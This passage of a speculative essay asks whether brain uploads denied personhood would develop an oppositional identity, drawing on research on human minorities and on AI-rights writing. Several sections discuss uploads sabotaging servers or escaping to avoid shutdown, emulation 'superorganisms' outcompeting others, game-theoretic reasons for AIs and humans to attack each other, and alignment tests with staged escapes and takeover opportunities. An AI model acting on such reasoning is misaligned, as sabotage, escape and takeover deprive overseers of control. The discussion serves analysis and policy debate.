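If Ogbu was right, surveys should show Black students valuing school less than White students do, or suffering more socially for doing well. James Ainsworth-Darnell and Douglas Downey tested this in the 1990s, expecting to confirm it, and found evidence against it. Black students said that they valued school. *Peer relations and school resistance* tested the theory again on a national survey of American high-school sophomores and found no sign that an oppositional culture explained racial differences in achievement. Such a culture did help to explain why boys get lower grades than girls despite equal or better test scores. Boys have no history of being conquered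 or enslaved as a group, so resistance to school can evidently grow without a history of exclusion, and a long history of exclusion need not produce it.

Ogbu's defenders can reply that students tell interviewers what sounds good. Roslyn Mickelson reported in 1990 that African Americans agreed with general statements about education and success, but agreed less that those statements applied to people like them. They doubted that others would reward their education, but they did not scorn education itself. Ruth's upload could likewise think highly of contracts and elections but expect nothing from either.

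Some people oppose how they are treated by succeeding on the majority's terms. Carla O'Connor (1997) described Black teenagers who thought society's talk of opportunity was hypocritical and saw success at school as a way to defy it. An upload working as a land surveyor might likewise defy legislators who say it cannot think by doing excellent work, while also campaigning against them.

### A quicker reaction

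The process Ogbu described takes generations. The sociologists Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut described a faster one, which they called reactive ethnicity. When a country receives immigrants with hostility, the immigrants' children identify more strongly with their parents' nationality than they otherwise would.

*Legacies* (2001) followed teenage children of immigrants in southern Florida and southern California. Between two rounds of interviews, Californians voted for Proposition 187, which would have barred undocumented immigrants from public schools and most public health care. Many teenagers of Mexican descent who had called themselves American or Mexican American in the first round called themselves Mexican in the second.

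That happened within about three years, so uploads might also change what they call themselves without a long history of mistreatment. But a new label is weak evidence of hostility. A teenager who starts calling herself Mexican may be angry with the voters, proud of her grandmother, or both. She also has a Mexican identity to take up, while the nearest thing Ruth's upload has to a parental culture is Ruth's own, the culture of biological people.

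### How an oppositional culture could last

Even if some uploads came to reject biological norms, they would be a small minority living among people who accept them, and their views might die out. Economists have modelled when such views survive. Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues (2011), in *Formation and persistence of oppositional identities*, wanted to explain why an oppositional culture can persist for three or four generations after a group arrives. They divide a minority into "mainstream" members, who accept the majority's values, and "oppositional" members, who reject them. Everyone in the majority is mainstream. The other main assumptions are:

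- Mainstream people always do what the majority approves of, which brings an economic return, U. Oppositional people always do what it disapproves of.
- People choose how strongly to identify with their type. A strong identity takes effort, but it makes meeting people with other values less painful, so people who expect more of those meetings build a stronger one.
- Parents judge their children's lives by their own values and want the children to share them. A parent succeeds with probability τ, and a higher τ costs more effort.
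- A child whose parent fails copies a random role model. The openness of society, d, runs from 0, where all role models come from the minority, to 1, where they come from the whole population in proportion to numbers.

If the minority makes up a share q of the population, the chance that a role model comes from the majority is d × (1 − q). These role models are all mainstream, which works against an oppositional identity.

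Suppose there are only a few oppositional adults, and each adult has one child. Mainstream parents see little danger and make almost no effort, so nearly all their children copy a role model. Each oppositional adult then wins over an average of 1 − d(1 − q) children by example, and keeps τ of their own child by upbringing. Their numbers grow only if the two add up to more than one:

τ + 1 − d(1 − q) > 1, which means τ > d(1 − q)

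How hard oppositional parents try depends on what they think is at stake. Let F be how much they would hate doing what the majority approves of. Their stake is then F − U, since even they count the money. They keep trying until a little more effort would cost more than it is worth, which gives the model's main condition:

C(d(1 − q)) < F − U

Here C(x) is the cost of slightly more effort once τ has reached x. Bisin and colleagues prove that an oppositional culture can last alongside a mainstream one only if this condition holds. Otherwise the whole minority ends up mainstream.

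In this invented example, uploads are 2% of the population, F is 6 and C(x) is 10x. An older upload that mentors a newly started one has the role of the parent.

| Situation | d | U | τ the "parents" choose | τ they need | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads keep their wages and know many biological people | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | Dies out |
| A statute gives most of their wages to the firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Survives |
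| Uploads keep their wages, but firms isolate them | 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Survives |

Denying uploads personhood would mainly lower U, because an upload that cannot own what it earns, even if it keeps every rule, has less to gain by keeping them. Owners who cut uploads off from biological people would also lower d.

The model also predicts that raising U leaves fewer oppositional people but makes those who remain more committed, because they meet more people who disagree with them. If a state gave uploads back their wages, most might accept the state, while a few became harder to win over.

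Harassment by the majority also lowers U, and makes oppositional people identify more strongly with their type. In one version of the model, some members of the majority resent only the oppositional members of the minority but can't tell who they are, so they harass the whole minority in proportion to how common they think opposition is. Suppose one upload wipes a firm's records and bank clerks start treating every upload as a suspect. Honest uploads would then gain less by being honest, so some would stop, and the clerks' suspicion would seem justified. One society could therefore settle into little harassment and little opposition while an otherwise identical one settles into a lot of both.

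In another version, people resent the minority however its members behave, which leads to more opposition and racism in the long run than resentment that depends on conduct. Tennessee's statute is unconditional in the same way, because an upload is software no matter how it behaves.

Bisin and colleagues' most surprising prediction is that less segregation makes an oppositional culture more common. They expect oppositional people who often meet the majority to hold to their identity more firmly and try harder to pass on their values. They offer no data of their own, and the evidence for this prediction comes mostly from other studies. Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues (2016), in *Bend It Like Beckham*, used a British survey of ethnic minorities and found stronger ethnic identities in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones. Choice of neighbourhood doesn't easily explain this, since people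 with strong ethnic identities might be expected to move near others like themselves, which would produce the opposite pattern. But the result shows only a stronger separate identity, not that people in mixed areas were more hostile to their neighbours or less willing to follow British norms.

The closest evidence on norms again concerns "acting white". The 2011 article cites Roland Fryer and Paul Torelli, who found that White students with better grades had more friends of their own race, while among Black students this held only up to a grade average of about 3.5. A Black student with a 4.0 had on average 1.5 fewer same-race friends than a White student with the same grades, and the gap was larger in mostly White schools. Black classmates might be punishing success, but the gap could also arise without any rejection if advanced classes at mostly White schools have few other Black students.

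The model has two weaknesses as a guide to uploads. First, it explains how opposition spreads and lasts but not how it starts. If everyone in the minority is mainstream, they all stay mainstream, and the first uploads would probably all be mainstream. Second, the model's children begin without any values, whereas a newly started upload has values formed over an adult life. An older upload would find it harder to recruit Ruth's upload than to shape a child's values. The exception would be a copy of an oppositional upload, since it would hold its source's views from the start.

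### When a grievance becomes politics

In 2001 the psychologists Bernd Simon and Bert Klandermans described how a shared identity becomes political. In their account, the group's members share a grievance, blame an opponent for it, and try to win the wider society's support in the dispute.

Uploads in Tennessee would have the grievance as soon as enough of them had lost their wages. Their opponent could be the firms that keep the money or the legislators who voted for the statute. The third condition is harder to meet, because people can call on a community for support only if they belong to it. When Ruth's upload asks biological voters to side with it against the firm, it is speaking as a fellow citizen. Uploads that regarded humanity as a foreign power could bargain with it or fight it, but they would have no reason to expect the human public to support them.

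Politicised uploads could therefore be very hostile to a company or a governor without being hostile to biological people in general, whose votes they would need. Most of what alarms a government about an organised minority, such as marches, strikes and angry speeches, is hostility of this limited kind. Whether it also amounts to an oppositional identity depends on whether the minority still thinks it can persuade the majority.

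### Who protests and who turns away

If protest depends on still feeling part of the wider group, people who stop identifying with that group should feel colder toward it and also protest less. *Rejection-(dis)identification and ethnic political engagement among first-generation Latino immigrants* (Wiley, Lawrence and Figueroa, 2013) found this pattern in the United States. Immigrants who perceived more rejection identified less with Americans, and those who identified less with Americans were less willing to join a political struggle on behalf of their own ethnic group. Separately, attachment to that ethnic group made people more willing. So rejection could weaken protest by reducing identification with Americans, even while a strong ethnic identity sustained it. The study measured willingness, and people often say they will protest but then don't.

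The survey of Russian speakers also supports this, since in Estonia and Norway those who distrusted the majority were less willing to speak up against discrimination. A government that judged discontent only by the number of complaints would have mistaken its most alienated residents for contented ones.

Other research finds that people who identify with a wider group are less inclined to act on behalf of their own. Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011) found that reminding victims of the humanity they share with another group improved their attitudes towards it, but made them less willing to act together for change. Among Ingrian Finns, Mähönen and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2015) found that those who felt more Finnish thought it easier to be accepted as Finns, and were less inclined to try to improve their group's position.

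These results are compatible if the effect of a wider identity depends on whether the wider group seems to treat people as the members they feel they are. Someone who feels Finnish has no reason to organise if she expects Finns to accept her, but if they keep refusing her, she has a reason and also thinks she is entitled to better. Appeals to common humanity might then soothe uploads in a state that was slowly extending their rights, but infuriate them in Tennessee.

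In American survey research on Latinos, people who had personally experienced discrimination were less likely to vote and less trusting, especially if they thought of themselves primarily as American. Those who also identified with a Latino group often voted anyway, but they were still less trusting. Identifying as American apparently did little by itself to offset the effects of discrimination. This fits Simon and Klandermans, who expected people attached to both the minority and the wider community to protest.

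*Outsiders at the Ballot Box* (2026) gives better evidence about cause because it reports a randomized experiment, conducted with Muslim Turks in Germany. Some participants watched a video about hate crimes against Muslims, and others watched one about the electoral gains of an anti-Muslim far-right party. Both videos raised participants' intention to take part in politics and their solidarity with other Muslims, and shifted their votes towards left-wing parties. The effects came mostly from highly integrated participants, whom most theories expect to be the least interested in voting as a bloc.

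Ruth's upload is more like those participants than like a new arrival. It knows how a petition works and which party its neighbours vote for, and it would be shocked to find itself a target. The Swiss findings pointed the other way. Years later, narrowly refused applicants were, if anything, less active in informal politics than accepted ones. But the German participants were reacting within minutes to a threat against all Muslims, while the Swiss applicants were looking back on a personal refusal, so a refusal may well provoke a burst of activity that fades.

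None of the reported effects is hostile. Participants who felt threatened planned to vote for other German parties, presumably because they thought those parties would protect them. Uploads without the vote could not do this, and an experiment on people who can vote doesn't show what a threatened group would do instead.

### Support for the existing order

Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, tested more directly whether attachment to a low-status group is associated with rejecting the way society works. "System justification" means regarding existing social arrangements as fair, and researchers measure it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair".

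Two schools had disagreed about whether attachment to a low-status group makes people less inclined to defend the system. One, associated with John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji, held that it should, because defending the system means accepting that their group deserves its place. The other, which includes some of the researchers who wrote the meta-analysis, expected attached members to defend the system if they thought the ranking fair and unlikely to change.

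The meta-analysis combined 359 correlations from 84 papers, covering 395,855 people. The table shows the results for low-status groups as transformed correlations, which are almost the same as ordinary ones for values of this size.

| What people identified with | Number of correlations | Average correlation with thinking the system fair |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | 15 | .31 |
| Their own low-status group | 129 | −.02 (not significant) |
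| A politicised group, such as feminists | 22 | −.34 |

The middle row is good evidence that a separate identity need not be oppositional. On average, people who cared strongly about belonging to a low-status group thought society was about as fair as members who hardly cared. Within that row, attachment to the group correlated with slightly more support for the system where the ranking had some objective basis, as with universities (.14), or had not recently been disputed (.11). Elsewhere the correlation was about zero.

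The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. Caricati and colleagues counted an identity as politicised if its members were known for criticising their group's place in society, so a negative correlation with seeing the system as fair follows partly from the definition. The correlation also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in those views, and some feminists evidently think society is fairly decent on the whole.

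None of the studies changed how strongly people identified, so the meta-analysis cannot show that politicisation makes people reject the system. People who already thought the system unfair may have joined the movements. The researchers also judged which rankings were stable or had an objective basis, rather than asking the participants. The measures did not cover hatred of the majority, which is different from thinking that society is unfair.

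The results imply that an association offering uploads company and technical advice would not by itself turn its members against the state. An association that campaigned against the firms would have more members who thought the system unjust, though they might have held that view before joining.

### What uploads might do

Uploads could oppose their treatment in at least four ways, and the evidence from humans is much better on some than on others.

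Uploads denied personhood could petition and go to court. Ruth's upload might collect signatures, look for a biological relative with grounds to sue, and write to a candidate looking for a campaign issue. The evidence bears most directly on this kind of response. The Turkish participants in Germany leaned towards ordinary politics, and the young Dominicans of Haitian descent and the living dead of Uttar Pradesh went to the authorities that had refused them. All of them still claimed a place in the wider group. There is little reason to expect many uploads to do this, since few of the Swiss applicants who lacked citizenship were drawn to informal politics.

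Uploads could also respond by withdrawing. One might keep doing its surveying but stop writing to Martin, stop following the news and expect nothing more from anyone biological. The research on Latino immigrants and Russian speakers supports the idea that rejection is likely to lead to withdrawal, at least in attitudes and intentions, and the undocumented immigrants surveyed during the 2015 campaign seem to have drawn back even from their own group. A legislature could easily mistake withdrawal for acceptance of the law because no uploads were complaining about it.

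If no court will hear them, uploads might build their own institutions, such as an arbitration panel, a register of who copied whom, and a fund that a friendly biological trustee holds on their behalf. The best human parallel is the German families who made up at home for what Ohio's schools no longer taught. In the Bisin model, parents who fear losing their children to the majority make the same extra effort. We can't infer much from either about a group shut out of the courts altogether. Such institutions would be separate but could be friendly to biological people. They would become oppositional if, say, the panel punished members for testifying on behalf of a biological person.

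Uploads could commit sabotage. An upload that draws boundary maps could introduce small errors, and one that maintains a firm's servers could do much more damage. Either might do so only to avoid being switched off, with no thought of other uploads. The evidence on sabotage is very thin. Bisin and colleagues open with the riots in Los Angeles in 1992 and across France in 2005, where most of the rioters were French-born children of immigrants, but their model represents opposition only as doing things the majority rejects. The surveys cover warmth, trust and willingness to protest, and hardly anyone would admit to planning sabotage.

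Averages are also a poor guide when a few people can do most of the damage. Suppose a survey asked 1,000 uploads about sabotage, all of them answered honestly, and none had committed any. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or roughly 300 saboteurs among 100,000 uploads.

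## How far the human evidence carries over to uploads

An accurate emulation would have the social motives of the person it copied. If Ruth Dunmore hated being left out at school, her upload would hate being left out too. Tajfel and Turner's volunteers favoured their own group even when a researcher had invented the groups minutes earlier, so this bias doesn't seem to depend on shared ancestry. Firms would also have a commercial reason to preserve these motives, since a family that had paid to keep Ruth would notice if her upload no longer minded being ignored.

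The human evidence is a weaker guide to uploads if the emulation is inaccurate. The simulated fly needed some of its synapses corrected by hand, and a human emulation could have faults in the circuits for fear or trust. An upload with such a fault might remember Ruth's whole life and still react to being denied personhood much more calmly, or much worse, than she would have.

Even if the emulation is accurate, the human evidence applies to uploads only to the extent that their situation resembles the ones psychologists have studied. It differs in several ways, some of which make an oppositional identity more likely and others less likely.

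### Remembered rights and living relatives

Most of the minorities in the studies had never held what the state refused them. The Swiss applicants, for example, were seeking their first Swiss passport. Ruth's upload remembers forty years of voting, so it is closer to the Dominicans of Haitian descent and the living people in Uttar Pradesh who were officially recorded as dead, both of whom organised to recover what they had lost. Having once held a right probably makes being refused it hurt more, but it also leads people to try to regain the right rather than separate, as long as regaining it seems possible.

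In human families, the memory of a lost right fades, and someone whose grandmother lost the vote knows about it only from stories. Copying would prevent this. If a firm started Ruth's file eighty years after the scan, the new upload would remember voting in the last election before Ruth died and would learn that day that the right was gone. Uploads would therefore probably not get used to their position over the generations.

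Biological relatives, however, should slow the growth of a separate identity. Members of a minority usually have parents and children in the same minority, whereas nearly everyone Ruth's upload loves would be biological. Their affection would be evidence that not all biological humans reject uploads. A separate identity could still form. Most deaf children have hearing parents, yet many deaf people see themselves as members of a distinct culture with its own language. Uploads could also outlive their relatives. After sixty years, Ruth's upload might know no biological person who had met Ruth.

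### Loyalty to one's own copies

If an upload has copies, they would understand its position best, because they share its memories, jokes and legal status. Loyalty to them could crowd out loyalty to uploads in general, and it could grow even if uploads were not denied personhood.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy run by emulations, or "ems". He expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand very productive people and to organise their lives around clans, each made up of the copies of one original. Such a society would have many rival groups, and uploads might not see themselves as a single people.

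*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations, called superorganisms, whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Most of these sacrifices would be routine deletions. People work best when they are rested and interested, so a firm could save Ruth's upload on a good morning, start a copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion, but an upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

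Such groups could take over by outbidding other uploads for computers. Suppose a rented computer runs one upload at a time, and an upload that tires and rests earns $150 a day on it, while a series of fresh copies earns $240. Groups that accept deletion can bid the rent up to nearly $240, and once it passes $150, ordinary uploads can't afford to run. Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market in this way, and countries that banned the practice to fall behind those that allowed it.

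Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would let them accept the deletion of copies. Someone who agrees with Parfit that survival is a matter of psychological connection might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies took up her plans. Hanson replied in a post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that the paper was an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Such a mind would not need allies, whereas competing clans would have little reason to unite against biological humans.

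A superorganism could also be dangerous without any grievance. Shulman imagined two powers that could each destroy the other, with retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people in the attacking power would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could run new copies on captured hardware, so its members would consider the loss no worse than everyday deletion. None of the surveys of minorities covered people who see death this way, and the threat of switching off one saboteur would hardly deter them.

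Denying uploads personhood could make superorganisms more likely. If uploads are property, their owners may delete copies, and will prefer to copy minds that don't object to deletion. A right not to be deleted would protect ordinary uploads from having to compete with those copies. But if Shulman was right about rivalry between countries, one state could not enforce such a right for long without the cooperation of others.

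### Living on someone else's computer

The firm that owns the hardware could frighten Ruth's upload by threatening to switch it off, but it could also alter the upload to remove its resentment. A government can frighten a human minority into silence but can't remove their resentment this way, and this difference could undermine the whole case for applying human evidence to uploads.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what such editing might involve. They argue that if an AI merits moral consideration, aligning it (making its goals match human ones) could easily wrong it. To show how, they imagine Emma, an emulation that a company named OpenMind builds in 2080. Emma is not an upload, because the company starts from an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans. In the story, uploading a particular person is still far beyond anyone's abilities.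 But a firm that could edit Emma in these ways could do the same to Ruth's upload.

OpenMind tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, then watches whether she copies herself or tries to kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They make her afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They stage betrayals and bereavements to see whether her goals survive, and they make her averse to reflecting on her own values. Before selling her, the company also gives groups of copies, who don't know their world is simulated, apparent chances to overthrow humanity.

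After that treatment, Emma would probably never ask for personhood. A firm worried about resentful uploads might be tempted to treat them the same way, and we could then not use research on human minorities to judge how the uploads felt.

Bradley and Saad set out ten moral challenges of this kind, involving wrongs such as deception, brainwashing, destruction and the infliction of suffering. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such systems and that developers should wait until they have resolved the problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They discuss emulations now because useful ones are not about to arrive, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests, as companies have with the AI systems they already sell.

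An upload starts with human values, so its owner would have less to correct than Emma's makers did. But any refusal that gave uploads reason to be angry would also give their owners reason to edit them. The tests could do lasting harm even to uploads that nobody edited. If Ruth's upload knew that firms staged escapes as tests, it could not be sure that a court ruling in its favour was real, and a later concession might do little to win its trust.

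### Speed, and who goes first

Hanson expected a typical upload to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Even at ten times human speed, Ruth's upload would experience ten weeks of silence whenever Martin took a week to reply. The change in identity that researchers found among Arizona pupils after seven months might take three calendar weeks in an upload. A two-year review of the law would feel like twenty years to the upload.

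Speed therefore pushes towards separation. Conversation with a biological person would be painfully slow, and other fast uploads would be better company. An upload that could slow itself down might keep up a marriage, but a firm that hired out its labour would have little reason to let it slow down.

The first people to upload would also be unusual, since they might be rich, dying or very employable. Owners of uploads would probably look for cooperative ones. Shulman thought humanity might do best to shape early emulations in benevolent directions through selection and testing. Such uploads might be slower to take offence than the average participant in a psychology study.

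Copying would also make sabotage harder to predict. If 3% of people would turn to sabotage when owned by a firm, 100,000 uploads of different people would include about 3,000 saboteurs. With 100,000 copies of one person, there would be something closer to a 3% chance that most would turn to sabotage and a 97% chance that hardly any would. The copies would have different experiences, so the real result would be less extreme. A firm could study one copy closely before making the rest, which no government can do with a human minority, but a short test might not predict the effect of ten years of being denied personhood.

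### Conflict with no change of identity

Denying personhood could also cause conflict without changing how uploads see themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that if AIs have no enforceable rights, self-interest alone would give humans and AIs reason to fight. They write about highly capable AIs whose goals differ from those of humans, and their argument doesn't depend on the AIs being conscious or resentful.

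They treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or reprogramming it. The numbers below are their illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

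If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The same is true for humans, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect the worst.

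A law that only protected AIs from deletion, much like Muzyka's middle option for uploads, might not prevent a fight. Owners could still make the AIs work, so peace would require the AIs to get more from obeying than the 1,000 they get from fighting, and humans to get more than the 3,000 they would have if they left the AIs alone. If exploiting passive AIs yields 5,000 in total, the AIs can get 1,500 and humans 3,500. But if it yields only 3,999, no split satisfies both sides, since giving the AIs 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust such a promise, because every concession leaves humans worse off and humans could withdraw it later.

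They instead recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Trade benefits both sides and can continue indefinitely. If each exchange earns each side 3, each has 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could gain by attacking. Each side would still do best to attack if it expected an attack, but legally enforced contracts would give both a reason to expect peace.

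That calculation treats a gain in ten years as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein think discounting future gains would just mean more exchanges before peace paid off, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, peace would pay off only if neither side discounted the future by more than about 20% a year. An upload running at ten times human speed would experience ten years in each calendar year, so its limit would be about 2% per experienced year. The payoffs are illustrative, so the real limits could be much looser or tighter.

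Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs powerful enough to have some chance against humanity, which a single upload would not have. A large number of uploads might, but the model treats all AIs as one player. Copies of one person might act that way, but uploads of different people would each prefer that somebody else took the risk. Self-interest explains why a single upload might escape or tamper with the servers of the firm running it. Explaining why many different uploads would act together requires some organisation or common cause among them, which may well involve identity.

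Self-interest could also lead uploads to build their own legal system. A farmer who wants Ruth's upload to survey a field needs a binding agreement as much as the upload does. If the courts won't enforce one, the two could pay a third party to hold the fee, or agree on a private arbitrator. As uploads did more of the economy's work, the courts would lose their monopoly on settling disputes. A state could try to prevent this by recognising only the owner's contracts, much as Roman law let slaves trade with property that legally belonged to their masters. That would not help an upload whose owner had died or could not be traced.

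Biological customers would also belong to such a system, so it might unite the two groups more than it divides them. But an arbitrator has no police, so members might end up relying on threats to enforce decisions.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different reactions to the same policies.

| Policy | If conflict comes from interest | If it comes from identity |
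|---|---|---|
| Uploads may own property, make contracts and sue, but may never vote | Conflict mostly stops | Resentment continues if uploads think the ban unfair |
| Uploads have every right, but a compulsory register and hostile speeches single them out | Little effect | Uploads feel less human or closer to one another |
| Firms keep uploads' wages, for reasons the uploads accept | Conflict continues | Uploads feel less reason to unite |

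Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AIs need political rights. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens trade securely in the United States without full political rights, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

The human evidence gives each explanation some support. The Swiss applicants kept their wages and their right to sue, and they were no more distrustful after refusal, as the interest explanation would predict. The ban on German in Ohio's schools didn't reduce children's schooling, but it changed whom some of them later married, which interest alone can't easily explain.

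Evidence about trade is harder to classify. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite a randomised trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Perhaps trading gave them more to lose from war, but it could also have changed how they saw the other side.

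An experiment could separate the effects of loss from those of insult. Researchers could take money from some participants for a neutral reason, insult others without taking any money, and then let everyone pay to harm the group responsible. People who care only about their own payoff would not spend money on revenge. With real uploads, the clearest test would be whether hostility lasted after a state granted the rights it once refused.

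### If uploads gained the upper hand

Granting uploads full rights could also go badly for biological humans, even if no upload wished them harm. Shulman, drawing on Hanson's economic work, expected cheap copies to push wages for most jobs below what a biological person needs to live on, in an economy that might double every few weeks. Uploads that could keep their earnings might come to own most firms. Unrestricted copying would also push uploads' wages down towards the cost of the hardware, and whoever owned the computers would then gain most. If copies could also vote, they would gain political power too.

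Shared values would not stop uploads from voting against the interests of biological humans. Suppose the money that keeps one biological person in comfort could run fifty equally contented uploads (an invented figure). A kind voter who gave everyone's welfare equal weight would spend it on the uploads. Ruth's upload could vote that way with a clear conscience and leave biological humans a little poorer each year. Family loyalty and respect for other people's property might restrain it, but a long refusal to recognize it as a person could weaken both. Some people would not see the outcome as a disaster because they would regard uploads as humanity's descendants.

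Hanson thought ems would have a selfish reason to respect biological humans' property, because the same laws would protect their own. Salib and Goldstein also rely on self-interest. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would lose $500 in fees by doing them, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Very capable AIs might similarly pay people to maintain their servers, because their own computing time would be too valuable to spend on it. This works while the scarce resource is computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it were electricity, people and AIs would compete for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AIs would then be better off letting people starve.

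They therefore want AIs to have duties as well as rights. A court could stop enforcing an AI's contracts if the AI used its wealth to become more dangerous, and an AI with a bank account would have money to lose. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or have comprehensive privacy.

These limits might not matter to an AI that had never wanted privacy or children. Ruth's upload would remember having both, so rules that made its personhood safer for biological humans would also deny it things it remembered having. It could probably accept a limit on copying for the same reason it could accept a limit on copied votes, but losing its privacy would be much harder to accept. Salib and Goldstein oppose privacy rights for AIs because humans need to judge what AIs can do. With uploads, a state could learn much of that by checking how many copies are running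 and how fast, without reading their memories.
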